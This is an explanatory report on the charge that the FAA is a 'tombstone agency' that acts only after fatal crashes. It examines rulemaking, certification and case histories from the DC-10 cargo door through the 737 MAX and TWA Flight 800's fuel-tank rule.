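# Tombstone Regulation and Proactive Safety in Aviation Rulemaking

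## What is the tombstone charge, and how is an aviation safety rule made?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for civil aviation in the United States. These rules govern how manufacturers build aircraft, how airlines maintain them, who may fly them and what equipment they carry. Critics have long called the FAA a "tombstone agency", meaning that it changes its rules only after people have died. They want it to practice proactive safety, which means finding and reducing risks before they cause a fatal accident.

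The FAA has a good safety record despite its "tombstone" nickname. According to *How To Improve The Federal Aviation Administration's Ability To Deal With Safety* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, airline accidents killed 161 people in 1978, while road accidents killed 50,145. The agency historian Kraus (2023) recounts in *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* that in 1980 the major scheduled US airlines went a calendar year without a fatal accident for the first time. But the tombstone charge is about when and why the FAA acts, and the industry's safety does not settle that.

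The earliest known use of "tombstone agency" in print referred to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, rather than the FAA. Popik, in *Tombstone Agency*, found it in an October 1977 newspaper interview with James King of the NTSB. King had seen NTSB staff at work after a Boston transit accident and wondered whether the Board had to be a tombstone agency. "Do you really have to wait until an accident?" he asked. Accident investigators mostly do, but regulators don't, and King publicly attacked the FAA through the rest of the Carter years.

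Others made the same complaint. In December 1979, Washington Monthly called the pattern "blood-on-the-runway" safety. Two months later, GAO described the FAA's handling of individual safety problems as "reactive and ad hoc", though it hedged on whether this was the reality or only the perception. In 1985, Representative Norman Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, called the agency "merely reactive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Urges U.S. Action to Cut Aircraft Near-Misses*.

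Mary Schiavo, inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, made the tombstone phrase famous in 1996. Inspectors general usually report to agency heads and Congress and avoid publicity, but that spring Schiavo wrote in Newsweek that she had skipped conferences to avoid flying on marginal airlines, according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). On June 25, six weeks after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, she testified at a hearing published as the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996). She said FAA officials "wait for major loss of life before they will make a safety change", and that the tombstone nickname had been around for several administrations.

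Much of her evidence was about inspection rather than rulemaking, and a regulator can fail to act on its inspections even when its rules are good. She said that FAA staff had inspected the airline almost 5,000 times before the crash, but that the agency acted only afterwards.

### Three claims in one phrase

Critics who use the phrase tend to assert several things at once, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

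Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues reviewed civil air transport accidents from 1988 to 2003 and concluded that the "milestone accidents" they identified had led to significant changes in policy, regulation and technology. That is hardly damning by itself, since a crash is evidence and an agency that learned nothing from it would be worse. The claim that accidents trigger rules becomes an accusation only in its strict form, that nothing except a fatal crash ever produces a rule.

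The charge that the FAA ignores known hazards until someone dies is more serious, because it means officials had a warning and did not act on it. The standard example is the cargo door of the DC-10, a wide-body jet. In June 1972 a badly designed latch let a door blow off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Most of the controls failed, and the captain landed the plane by working the throttles. The NTSB immediately urged the FAA to require a fix on every DC-10. The FAA instead settled for a "gentlemen's agreement" in which the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, promised to modify the planes. In March 1974 a door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had left Paris without the promised changes, and all 346 people aboard died.

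The New Atlantis article *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?* points out that people who foresee a disaster rarely know for certain that it will happen, much less how soon. Neglected warnings look terrible after a crash, but hardly anyone goes back to count the warnings that weren't followed by one.

Critics also complain that rules come slowly even after deaths. Washington Monthly cited a 1975 GAO finding that the FAA took an average of 24 months, and in some cases more than five years, to issue a final change once it had approved a rulemaking. In September 1978 an airliner and a small plane collided over San Diego, killing more people than any earlier civil aviation accident in US airspace. A year later the FAA still did not expect a working collision-avoidance system until the mid-1980s. The Los Angeles Times reported that Donald Engen, who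 ran the FAA in 1985, answered such critics by warning against a "do-something syndrome". Engen thought safety gains seldom come from a quick fix.

The history of one cockpit alarm, which warns pilots that they are flying too low, gives some support to each of these claims. The NTSB repeatedly asked the FAA to require the alarm, but the FAA did not, even after an airliner flew into the Everglades in clear weather. In 1973 the FAA replied that the device was not yet perfected, would cost $11,000 a plane and needed further study. On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people aboard. Two weeks later the FAA adopted a rule requiring the alarm, though pressure from airlines then delayed the compliance deadline for two years.

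### Who decides

Of the agencies involved, only the FAA can write an aviation safety rule. The NTSB investigates accidents and issues formal safety recommendations, which the FAA must answer but need not follow. "We regulate by raised eyebrows," the Board's vice chairman, Elwood Driver, told Washington Monthly. The Board lacks regulatory power because an agency that both enforced rules and investigated crashes would have to investigate itself. The FAA must also consider costs, while the NTSB has no duty to consider what its recommendations would cost. Michael Huerta, a former FAA administrator, told the trade publication The Air Current that this difference creates "tension" between the two agencies.

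Congress can order the FAA to make a rule, or it can write the requirement directly into law. Such orders typically bypass the economic test that applies to the FAA's own proposals. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews costly rules that agencies propose.

The history of cockpit voice recorders shows how the NTSB, the FAA and Congress interact. The NTSB first asked for longer recordings in 1999. In 2023 the FAA proposed to require 25 hours instead of two, but only on newly built aircraft, because it judged refitting the existing fleet too expensive. In 2024, after several close calls in which newer sound had overwritten the evidence, Congress required the longer recorders on both new and existing commercial aircraft.

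Critics often trace the FAA's caution to its legal mandate. Congress created the agency's first ancestor, the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, in 1926 mainly to promote air commerce. The 1958 law that set up the modern agency gave safety a higher priority but kept the duty to promote. Schiavo argued that nobody can do both jobs. As evidence, she described a letter from a former FAA head who wanted her office to stop investigating counterfeit aircraft parts because the agency had to promote aviation. Bud Shuster, the Republican who chaired the full House committee, called the issue a red herring, since the law had put safety first for decades.

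Later in 1996 Congress replaced "promote" with "encourage". It said the change was meant to address public perceptions of a conflict, not to "require any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". Schiavo had warned the House Subcommittee on Aviation that deleting the word would be "a simple word fix" without a change of culture. The current statute names safety as the highest priority but still asks the FAA to encourage airlines to "earn adequate profits and attract capital". At an NTSB hearing in 2024, an FAA employee who oversaw Boeing's factories readily agreed that the agency has a dual mandate.

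### From request to compliance date

Rulemaking is the legal process by which a US agency proposes a rule, takes public comment and issues a final version. The idea for a rule can come from an NTSB recommendation, from Congress, from FAA staff or from a petition. In the 1970s, a Ralph Nader consumer group and the flight attendants' union petitioned the FAA to require seats that could withstand at least as much force as the people sitting in them. The FAA agreed that seats needed improvement but said that research had to come first and would take at least four more years. Nader complained that early in the Reagan presidency, new officials dropped a long-standing consumer proposal for stronger seat fastenings and several of the FAA's own initiatives.

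The FAA may next refer the problem to an advisory committee of manufacturers, airlines, unions and outside experts. In June 1978 it set up SAFER, a committee on aircraft fires, with a two-year term, but the committee did not meet until May 1979. Supporters considered it the first coordinated approach to a complicated subject, while skeptics thought the industry had devised it to delay regulation. Both could be right, since the people who know most about cabin materials and fuel tanks work for the companies that would have to pay for a rule.

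FAA staff then draft the proposal and its economic case. Executive orders going back to 1978 require a cost-benefit analysis for rules with large economic effects, which compares in money what the rule would cost with the harm it would prevent. Most of the benefit of a safety rule usually comes from preventing deaths, and officials count each death prevented at the value of a statistical life, a sum derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The Department of Transportation used that figure in 2024.

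Costs and benefits arrive in different years, so analysts convert both to present value, which is what a future sum is worth today after a yearly discount. At a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 7 percent a year, preventing a death ten years from now has a present value of about $7 million.

A rule's benefits are much easier to estimate when the hazard has already killed people. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, says that justifying an aviation rule is largely a matter of citing past deaths and arguing that the rule will prevent more. In 2013 the NTSB asked for crash-resistant recorders on small turbine aircraft. The FAA estimated the cost at about $180 million and replied that it had no way of estimating how many lives the extra data would save. The NTSB later conceded that the lack of a recorder never causes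 an accident. If The Air Current is right that the cost-benefit test is biased toward costs that are easy to count, then some of what critics attribute to the FAA's character results from the test its rules have to pass.

Once a proposal passes these reviews, the FAA publishes it as a notice of proposed rulemaking, sometimes after an "advance" notice that only raises the issue. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the public send comments, and the FAA may hold hearings. It can then change the proposal, withdraw it or issue a final rule. If a danger is urgent, the agency can waive the comment stage. Huerta defends the usual slowness as deliberate, because comments alert officials to consequences they had not foreseen.

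A final rule protects no one until its compliance date. In December 1995 the government adopted a rule that held airlines flying aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to the same or equivalent standards as the major carriers. Fifteen months later, 33 of the 39 commuter airlines had complied, according to the FAA's chronology.

### Directives and voluntary fixes

Before a new aircraft type enters service, an FAA regional office checks its design against the existing rules, a process that the National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making* distinguishes from writing the rules. If an unsafe condition turns up later in that type or one of its parts, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it, more quickly than it can make a new rule. The FAA chose not to issue a directive for the DC-10 door.

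The FAA can issue a directive within days of a fault, even if nobody has died. In April 1997 it ordered inspections of certain engines on five Boeing 777s after ball bearings had failed on two British 777s. That month the tail of a German-made helicopter reportedly broke off over New York, and the crash killed one person. Ten days later the FAA issued a directive to inspect similar helicopters, and a day later it grounded all 132 of the model in the country until operators had checked them for cracks. Other directives go through a proposal stage, as rules do. In May 1997 the FAA proposed to require ice detectors on the Embraer 120, four months after one had stalled in snowy weather near Detroit, killing 29 people. Anyone testing the tombstone charge therefore has to decide whether directives count, because if they do, the strict version of the charge is false.

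Companies can also act without an order. McDonnell Douglas sent DC-10 operators service bulletins recommending changes to the cargo door, but Reason reported that a crew could still force the door closed without latching it properly. A voluntary measure needs no proposal, comment period or economic analysis, so it can start early, but the FAA cannot penalize an airline that skips it. In May 1997 the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, said its members would begin installing fire suppression systems in the cargo holds of passenger planes and that it expected the work to take five years.

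## Do aviation rules change only after fatal accidents?

The FAA proposed its rule on ground-proximity alarms on September 12, 1974, eleven weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles on December 1. The agency issued the rule seventeen days after the crash, and it is now a standard example for the claim that aviation rules change only after fatal accidents. Some other rules attributed to crashes were also already being written when the crashes happened. In other cases, a closer reading of the record makes the FAA look worse.

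### Rules that followed deaths

The FAA had resisted the alarm for years before it proposed the rule. According to an April 1972 NTSB accident report, the NTSB had asked for audible altitude warnings in January 1969, for work on a ground-proximity device in November 1971, and, in February 1972, for a requirement that every airliner carry one. The FAA answered the 1969 request by pointing to a rule on altitude alerters, which tell pilots that they are nearing an altitude they have selected. The NTSB found that these alerters gave no information about the ground during the final approach. The FAA answered the later requests by calling existing instruments and procedures "safe and adequate", provided that crews kept proper cockpit discipline. The NTSB replied that in several crashes something unusual had distracted the crew, so discipline had broken down just when they needed the altimeter.

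By September 1974 the FAA had changed its mind. Six days after the proposal, a House subcommittee held a hearing on ground proximity warning systems, published as the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Oversight of FAA, ground proximity warning system* (1974). The FAA's final rule, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, cites several airline crashes in which crews accidentally flew into the ground. Fatal accidents therefore contributed to the rule, but most of them were earlier ones.

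The Dulles crash may have sped up the rule. The proposal would have required a simpler altitude alarm within six months as an interim step. The final version dropped that step and moved the deadline for the full system up to December 1, 1975, the first anniversary of the crash. *Boeing 727-231*, the FAA's case history of the accident, nevertheless treats the alarm requirement as the most significant action to result from it. In a later rulemaking notice, the FAA instead credited studies of such accidents and the NTSB's recommendations.

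In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, descending to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, but landed safely. Safety specialists call such an event a precursor, meaning a near miss or malfunction that could have led to an accident and shows that the hazard exists. United investigated, spoke to the Dulles control tower and warned its own pilots, but saw no need to send the FAA recommendations. Within two months the TWA crew flew into the mountain. The FAA now thinks that circulating United's findings more widely might have prevented the crash.

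Work on fire-resistant seats also began before the accident credited with them. On June 2, 1983, fire broke out behind a lavatory on Air Canada Flight 797. The pilots landed near Cincinnati, but about 90 seconds into the evacuation, the whole cabin caught fire, fed by fresh air from the open doors, and the 23 people still inside died. Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety*, a list from an online history magazine, credits the accident with fire-blocking seat materials and floor lighting. But the FAA (1984) traced its seat rule to SAFER, the advisory committee on aircraft fires that it had set up in 1978, and to laboratory work with NASA on layers that shield the foam in a cushion. The FAA proposed the rule later in 1983 and issued it in October 1984.

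Airlines then replaced 650,000 cushions. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Survivability* (2022), the new cushions gave passengers 40 to 60 more seconds to get out under test conditions. The crash probably helped get the rule adopted, but the FAA could not have written it so soon without the earlier research.

Two major crashes had warned the FAA about wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, before Delta Flight 191 crashed in 1985. An airplane flying into a thunderstorm's downdraft first meets a headwind, which lifts it, and then a tailwind, which takes that lift away close to the ground. An Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in such winds at New York's Kennedy airport in 1975, killing 113 people, and a Pan Am jet crashed in them near New Orleans in 1982, killing 153. The FAA put wind sensors around airports but did not require warning equipment in cockpits. On August 2, 1985, the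 Delta flight flew into a downdraft on approach to Dallas/Fort Worth and crashed. Origins reports that the crash killed 136 of the 163 people aboard and a driver on a nearby highway.

The NTSB blamed the crew's decision to fly through the storm, but it also criticized the lack of wind shear detection equipment and training. The FAA required both in 1988. The three crashes had killed about 400 people in ten years. Part of the delay was technical, since NASA developed a forward-looking airborne radar for wind shear only after the Delta crash, but pilots could have been trained without it.

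Aging aircraft are a harder case, because the FAA had acted, but on too small a scale. On early Boeing 737s, glue was meant to carry the load where fuselage panels overlapped. Where the glue failed, the rivets took the load, and many small cracks could grow from neighboring rivet holes and suddenly join. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* lists the warnings in order. Operators reported corrosion in these joints in 1970. Boeing redesigned the joint in 1972, and in 1974 it advised airlines to inspect older aircraft for cracks, though none had yet appeared in service. By 1987, cracks had appeared at four joints. Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints on both sides of the fuselage, but the FAA's directive that year covered only one pair.

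On April 28, 1988, a joint that the directive did not cover failed on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 at 24,000 feet. An 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away and a flight attendant was swept out. The other 94 people on board survived. An FAA employee testified that the agency had limited the directive because its statistics showed that the chosen joints were more likely to crack, and because inspecting the rest would have been a lot of work. Engineers had also assumed that a growing crack would make the skin flap open and release the pressure safely, and tests had seemed to confirm this. Investigators also found that the airline's mechanics had inspected one of the joints the directive did cover and missed cracks that the required method should have caught.

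After the accident, the FAA introduced corrosion programs, further directives and new fatigue-testing standards. The last major measure was an inspection rule for widespread fatigue damage. It took effect in January 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, almost 23 years after the accident, which killed one person.

### The cargo fire rule

The cargo fire rule is the critics' best evidence among these cases. From 1952 the rules allowed "Class D" cargo holds, which needed no extinguisher and soon no smoke detector either. Regulators expected a fire in a sealed, lined hold to use up its oxygen and die down. They had small holds in mind, since few then exceeded 200 cubic feet. Manufacturers later built Class D holds as large as 1,630 cubic feet, which could contain enough air for a fire to burn through the liner.

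In 1980, a fire that reportedly began in a Class D cargo hold destroyed a Saudi Arabian Airlines jet and killed 301 people. The FAA responded by requiring tougher liners and limiting the holds to 1,000 cubic feet in new aircraft types. In February 1988, undeclared chemicals started a fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet. Nobody died, but the fire badly damaged the cabin floor. The NTSB asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in all Class D holds, but the FAA declined, citing what the NTSB summarizes as "unwarranted costs".

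According to the FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998), the agency reviewed the record after the 1988 fire, counted a dozen fires in Class D holds over two decades, and later learned of seven more. Most did little or no damage. The exception among the seven was ValuJet Flight 592, on which oxygen generators packed as cargo started a fire on May 11, 1996, and all 110 people aboard died.

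The NTSB concluded that the flight would likely not have crashed if the FAA had adopted the 1988 recommendation, and it named the FAA's failure to do so as one of three probable causes. *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, the FAA's case history of the crash, states more cautiously that an extinguisher might not have controlled a fire that was producing its own oxygen, but that a smoke detector could have kept the airplane on the ground or brought it back sooner.

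The FAA proposed new standards in June 1997, issued them in February 1998 and gave airlines until early 2001 to comply. The hazard, the remedy and the NTSB's request were all ten years old by then. But the FAA's reasoning also included a danger that had not yet occurred in any real fire. Its tests had shown that the flammable propellants in newer aerosol cans could explode in a burning suitcase and break the liner.

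### Lutte and Bowen's six crashes

Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tried to test the nickname with numbers. They took the six accidents between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline lost a flight and at least 100 people died. For each they counted what the FAA did in the twelve months before and after: rules proposed and issued, several kinds of inspection, fines, warning letters, and suspended or revoked certificates. They then asked airline safety staff, pilots, FAA inspectors, NTSB investigators and academics how much each activity improved safety, and used the average answers as weights. With *A* for the count of an activity and *w* for its weight, the rating for a year is

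(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

The rating rose after all four accidents in the United States and fell after both accidents abroad. Lutte and Bowen concluded that the FAA deserved its reputation. The table shows their overall result alongside their count of new rules.

| Accident | Place | Change in overall rating | Change in number of new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
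| Pan Am 103 (1988) | Scotland | −11.5% | +3 |
| United 232 (1989) | Iowa | +29.6% | +6 |
| USAir 427 (1994) | Pennsylvania | +4.9% | +2 |
| American 965 (1995) | Colombia | −9.9% | +4 |
| ValuJet 592 (1996) | Florida | +267.6% | +5 |
| TWA 800 (1996) | New York | +45.2% | −5 |

The overall rating mostly measures inspections. The formula adds up raw counts, and inspectors make hundreds or thousands of visits a year, while only a few new rules are issued. It also gives a rule a lower weight than an inspection, so a rule binding every airline counts for less than one unannounced check of one airplane's maintenance. Across the six cases, unannounced maintenance checks rose by 2,229, new rules by 15, and proposed rules by 1.

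The rule counts don't follow the pattern of the main result either. The FAA issued more new rules after both foreign accidents and fewer after TWA 800. Even the increases are weak evidence of how the FAA responds to a crash. Rulemaking usually takes years, so the agency had probably started work before the accident on most of the rules it issued in the following twelve months. The number of proposed rules is a better sign of a reaction, and it barely changed.

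The sample is also very small, at six accidents. If two declines fell at random among the six, they would both follow the two foreign accidents one time in fifteen. One of those two was a bombing, so the foreign accidents differed from the domestic ones in more than location. The study has no comparison with years without a crash, so the 4.9 percent rise after USAir 427 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The study gives reasonable evidence that FAA inspectors get busier after a big domestic crash, but it cannot show that rule changes require such a crash.

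### The rules missing from the list

Lists such as the one in Origins cannot show that aviation's rules change only after disasters, though they seem to support the saying among pilots and safety officials that the rules are "written in blood". Its compilers started with famous disasters, going back to the 1931 crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and asked what changed afterwards. Every entry therefore involves a disaster, usually a crash, and a rule that no disaster had prompted could not appear, however important it was.

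A fair test would take a sample of all the rules the FAA issued in some period and count how many resulted from a fatal accident. The count would depend on how direct the link had to be, since any rule about fire or terrain has some earlier crash in its history. The ground-proximity rule shows how easily people attribute a rule to the latest crash.

The sample would include many rules that few people outside the industry have heard of. In 2007, for instance, the FAA set general standards for protecting aircraft electronics from strong radio fields, such as those near radar and broadcast transmitters, even though it had no fatal airline crash to cite. It had been imposing similar requirements on individual designs since the 1980s, as electronic controls replaced cables and pulleys.

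### Proof before the first flight

The largest body of rules missing from such lists governs the design of new aircraft. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner in the United States until the FAA has issued a type certificate, its approval of the design. The manufacturer has to prove that the design is safe enough before the airliner carries any paying passengers.

For aircraft systems, the proof starts from the principle that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. FAA rules have included this principle in some form since 1970. Engineers consider how each function of the airplane could fail and classify each failure by its effect. FAA guidance assigns approximate probabilities to the classes.

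| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew close to overload | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion or less |

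The one-in-a-billion figure came from the accident record. Around the time regulators chose it, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That makes one system-caused accident in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

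(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So even the rule that requires safety in advance has a target that is based on past crashes, but it applies to failures that have never happened. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At the permitted rate, a particular catastrophic failure would have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

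Engineers can't directly test whether a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, because one airplane would take about 114,000 years to fly that long. They calculate the probability instead. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a disaster requires both to fail in the same hour, the combined probability is about 1 in 10 billion. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and a shared power supply or a leaking pipe can disable both parts at once. The result also depends on classifying each failure correctly.

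When an aircraft design has a "novel or unusual" feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one design. It did so in the 1980s for the Airbus A320, the first airliner with fully digital electronic flight controls. Special conditions have the force of rules, and the FAA normally writes them before the aircraft enters service.

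### The 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 tested whether a manufacturer could prove a design safe in advance and whether the FAA would act without a death. Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries, which are light and powerful but can overheat in a self-sustaining reaction. The existing rules were written for older battery chemistries, so in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions. Boeing had to show, among other things, that the batteries would not heat up uncontrollably and that escaping gas or fluid would not damage essential equipment. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

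In January 2013, the FAA grounded every US-registered Boeing 787 after two battery failures, though nobody had died. On January 7, a battery caught fire on an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA issued the grounding order the same day. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate of how often the batteries would fail had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA had last grounded a whole airliner type in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people.

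The aircraft stayed grounded until Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel box that vents outside the fuselage. The FAA approved the change in April, though investigators still did not know what had started either failure. The NTSB later faulted Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for not noticing that omission.

The FAA's certification had missed the hazard, but the agency then responded the way critics ask it to. Grounding the 787 was also an unusually easy decision. Two burned batteries were hard to dismiss, and United was the only US airline flying the 787, with six of them. The grounding cost Boeing and the Japanese airlines far more than it cost US carriers.

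### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 under the same system of advance proof. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The failure began when Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had rated such an activation catastrophic, the software could not have depended on a single sensor. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator without reproducing the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced several alarms at once. A House committee reported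 in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about the hazard. It ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the same failure, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials judged that the fix would arrive in time. The Ethiopian flight crashed about four months after the order, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had.

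The MAX shows that an advance safety analysis can fail even when its arithmetic is correct, because the maximum probability allowed for a failure depends on a judgment about what pilots will do. The FAA's August 2024 revision of its system-safety rule addresses some other weaknesses. It applies the same failure classes more consistently across systems, including flight controls and engines, and explicitly bars designs in which one failure could cause a catastrophe. It also limits reliance on backups that could already have failed unnoticed. If a hidden failure would leave the airplane one further failure from catastrophe, the manufacturer must show that adding another backup is impractical, that the further failure is rare, and that the hidden failure has no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being present.

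The revision neither clearly supports nor contradicts the tombstone argument. The FAA justified it by citing accidents and incidents in service, as well as the risks of new flight-control technology. Expert groups had recommended much of it by 2010, and manufacturers selling in Europe already had to meet similar standards.

### Which version of the charge survives

Aviation rules can change without a fatal accident. The FAA wrote special conditions for the 787's batteries before the airplane carried anyone, and later grounded it even though the batteries had killed no one.

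The FAA has sometimes left known hazards alone until people died, most clearly with the cargo holds. In the Aloha 737 and MAX cases, officials responded to the warning but did less than the hazard required. Nobody knows how typical such cases are, because there is no count of the warnings that the FAA heeded or of those that were not followed by an accident.

The complaint about delay is the best supported. Ten years passed between the NTSB's request and the cargo rule, and thirteen between the Kennedy airport crash and the wind-shear rule. Delay is worst when a rule would require changes to airplanes already in service. A manufacturer must prove a new design safe before selling it, so waiting costs it money. But the FAA must prove that a change to the existing fleet is worth its cost, and airlines save money in the meantime. The alarms, seat cushions and cargo extinguishers were all additions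 to airplanes in service, and the FAA required each only after people had died.

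## Why did the fuel-tank rule take twelve years after TWA Flight 800?

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996, twelve minutes after leaving New York's Kennedy airport. All 230 people aboard died. Fuel vapor in a nearly empty tank had ignited. Five months after the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive vapor in their tanks. The FAA issued a rule in July 2008 and gave airlines until about 2017 to modify the airplanes they already had.

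The delay was partly technical. Military aircraft had carried protection against fuel-tank explosions for decades, but in 1996 the equipment was too heavy and unreliable for airliners. The FAA's own engineers did much of the work that made it practical.

### How a nearly empty tank explodes

A tank explosion needs fuel vapor, oxygen and a source of ignition. The 747's center tank, between the wings, could hold 12,890 gallons, but crews filled the wing tanks first, and the flight to Paris needed no fuel in the center tank. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airways Flight 800, N93119*, the tank held about 50 gallons that the pumps could not reach.

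The airplane's air-conditioning units sat beneath this tank. On a hot day at Kennedy, two of them had run for about two and a half hours before departure. When the NTSB recreated the flight with a similar 747, it measured temperatures of up to 145°F in the space above the fuel. The heat evaporated some of the leftover fuel and filled the tank with vapor. As the airplane climbed, the pressure in the tank fell, but the tank cooled only slowly. By 13,700 feet, where the tank exploded, the vapor would have taken very little energy to ignite.

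Investigators never established what ignited the vapor in the tank. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* names a short circuit outside the tank as the most likely source. The fuel gauge's wires normally carried only a few volts, but they ran alongside wires carrying 115 volts, and a short circuit could have sent the higher voltage into the tank. The gauge's sensors were supposed to withstand that voltage, and new ones had passed tests at 2,000 volts, but the FAA found that some sparked at as little as 50 volts after more than 30 years in service.

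Many witnesses reported a streak of light, so the FBI investigated the crash as a possible missile attack or bombing. Examiners found no trace of either in the wreckage. Newsday's *Honor TWA Flight 800 victims with the truth* (2026) reports that some victims' families are still pursuing the missile theory in federal court, without real evidence.

### Taking away the oxygen

Inerting means lowering the oxygen in a tank's vapor space, usually by adding nitrogen, so that the vapor cannot explode. Air is about 21 percent oxygen. The military aimed for 9 percent or less because its tanks had to survive incendiary bullets.

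Jet engines already supply compressed air to other systems on an airplane. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting* (1998) explains how a membrane system turns this air into inerting gas. The system forces the air through a bundle of very thin hollow tubes. Oxygen escapes through the tube walls more easily than nitrogen, and the system dumps it overboard. The remaining nitrogen-enriched air, usually with less than 5 percent oxygen, flows into the fuel tank. The supply has to continue during the flight because outside air enters the tank as the engines burn fuel and as the airplane descends.

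The US Air Force began inerting fuel tanks within a few years of the Second World War. Its B-50 bombers used engine exhaust and its B-36s and B-47s used carbon dioxide or dry ice, but it abandoned both methods because of technical problems. The C-5 transport later carried liquid nitrogen, which was heavy and needed refilling on the ground, and the newer C-17 made its own nitrogen in flight. These nitrogen systems prevented explosions very effectively, but they went less than 200 hours between failures. The Air Force installed them only on aircraft that an enemy was likely to shoot at. Even Air Force One, itself a 747, had no explosion protection in its tanks.

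### Removing sparks or removing vapor

Civil regulators and manufacturers assumed that they could keep every ignition source out of a fuel tank, so the vapor inside would not matter. They designed each pump and sensor to be "explosion proof" and then left it in place without scheduled inspections until it failed.

Several explosions before 1996 should have raised doubts about this approach. Lightning ignited fuel tanks on a Pan Am 707 over Maryland in 1963 and an Iranian Air Force 747 near Madrid in 1976, killing everyone aboard both airplanes. In 1989 a bomb on an Avianca 727 in Colombia punctured the center tank, and the NTSB concluded that the airplane would have held together if the fuel vapor had not exploded.

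The closest precedent came in May 1990, when the empty center tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded as the airplane was leaving its gate in Manila, killing eight people. As with TWA 800, the weather was warm, the tank sat above heat sources, and nobody identified the ignition source. Officials responded to these accidents by trying to prevent ignition. The 1963 crash led to research and new standards on lightning, and after Manila, 737 operators stopped running fuel pumps for long periods in empty center tanks.

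On December 13, 1996, the NTSB challenged the reliance on preventing ignition alone. In recommendation A-96-174, it asked the FAA to require changes such as nitrogen inerting, or insulation between the tank and nearby heat sources, on new designs and "where feasible" on existing airplanes. In a companion recommendation, it proposed putting cool fuel into the 747's center tank before flights as a stopgap. The NTSB's final report listed the reliance on preventing ignition alone as a contributing cause of the crash.

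The FAA asked for public comment in April 1997. Manufacturers and airlines answered in July that fuel systems were already very safe and that changes might introduce new risks. Late that year the FAA decided to write a rule on ignition sources and, at the same time, ask an advisory group of industry and government experts what could be done about the fuel vapor.

### The two working groups

The first working group had six months to study the problem. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) compared several ways to make fuel tanks less flammable.

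| Option | Estimated cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Ventilating the area around the air-conditioning packs | $3.5 billion |
| Filling center tanks with nitrogen at the airport | $3 billion to $4 billion |
| Switching to a fuel that evaporates less easily | $15 billion in the US, $60 billion elsewhere |
| Foam or onboard inerting | At least $20 billion |

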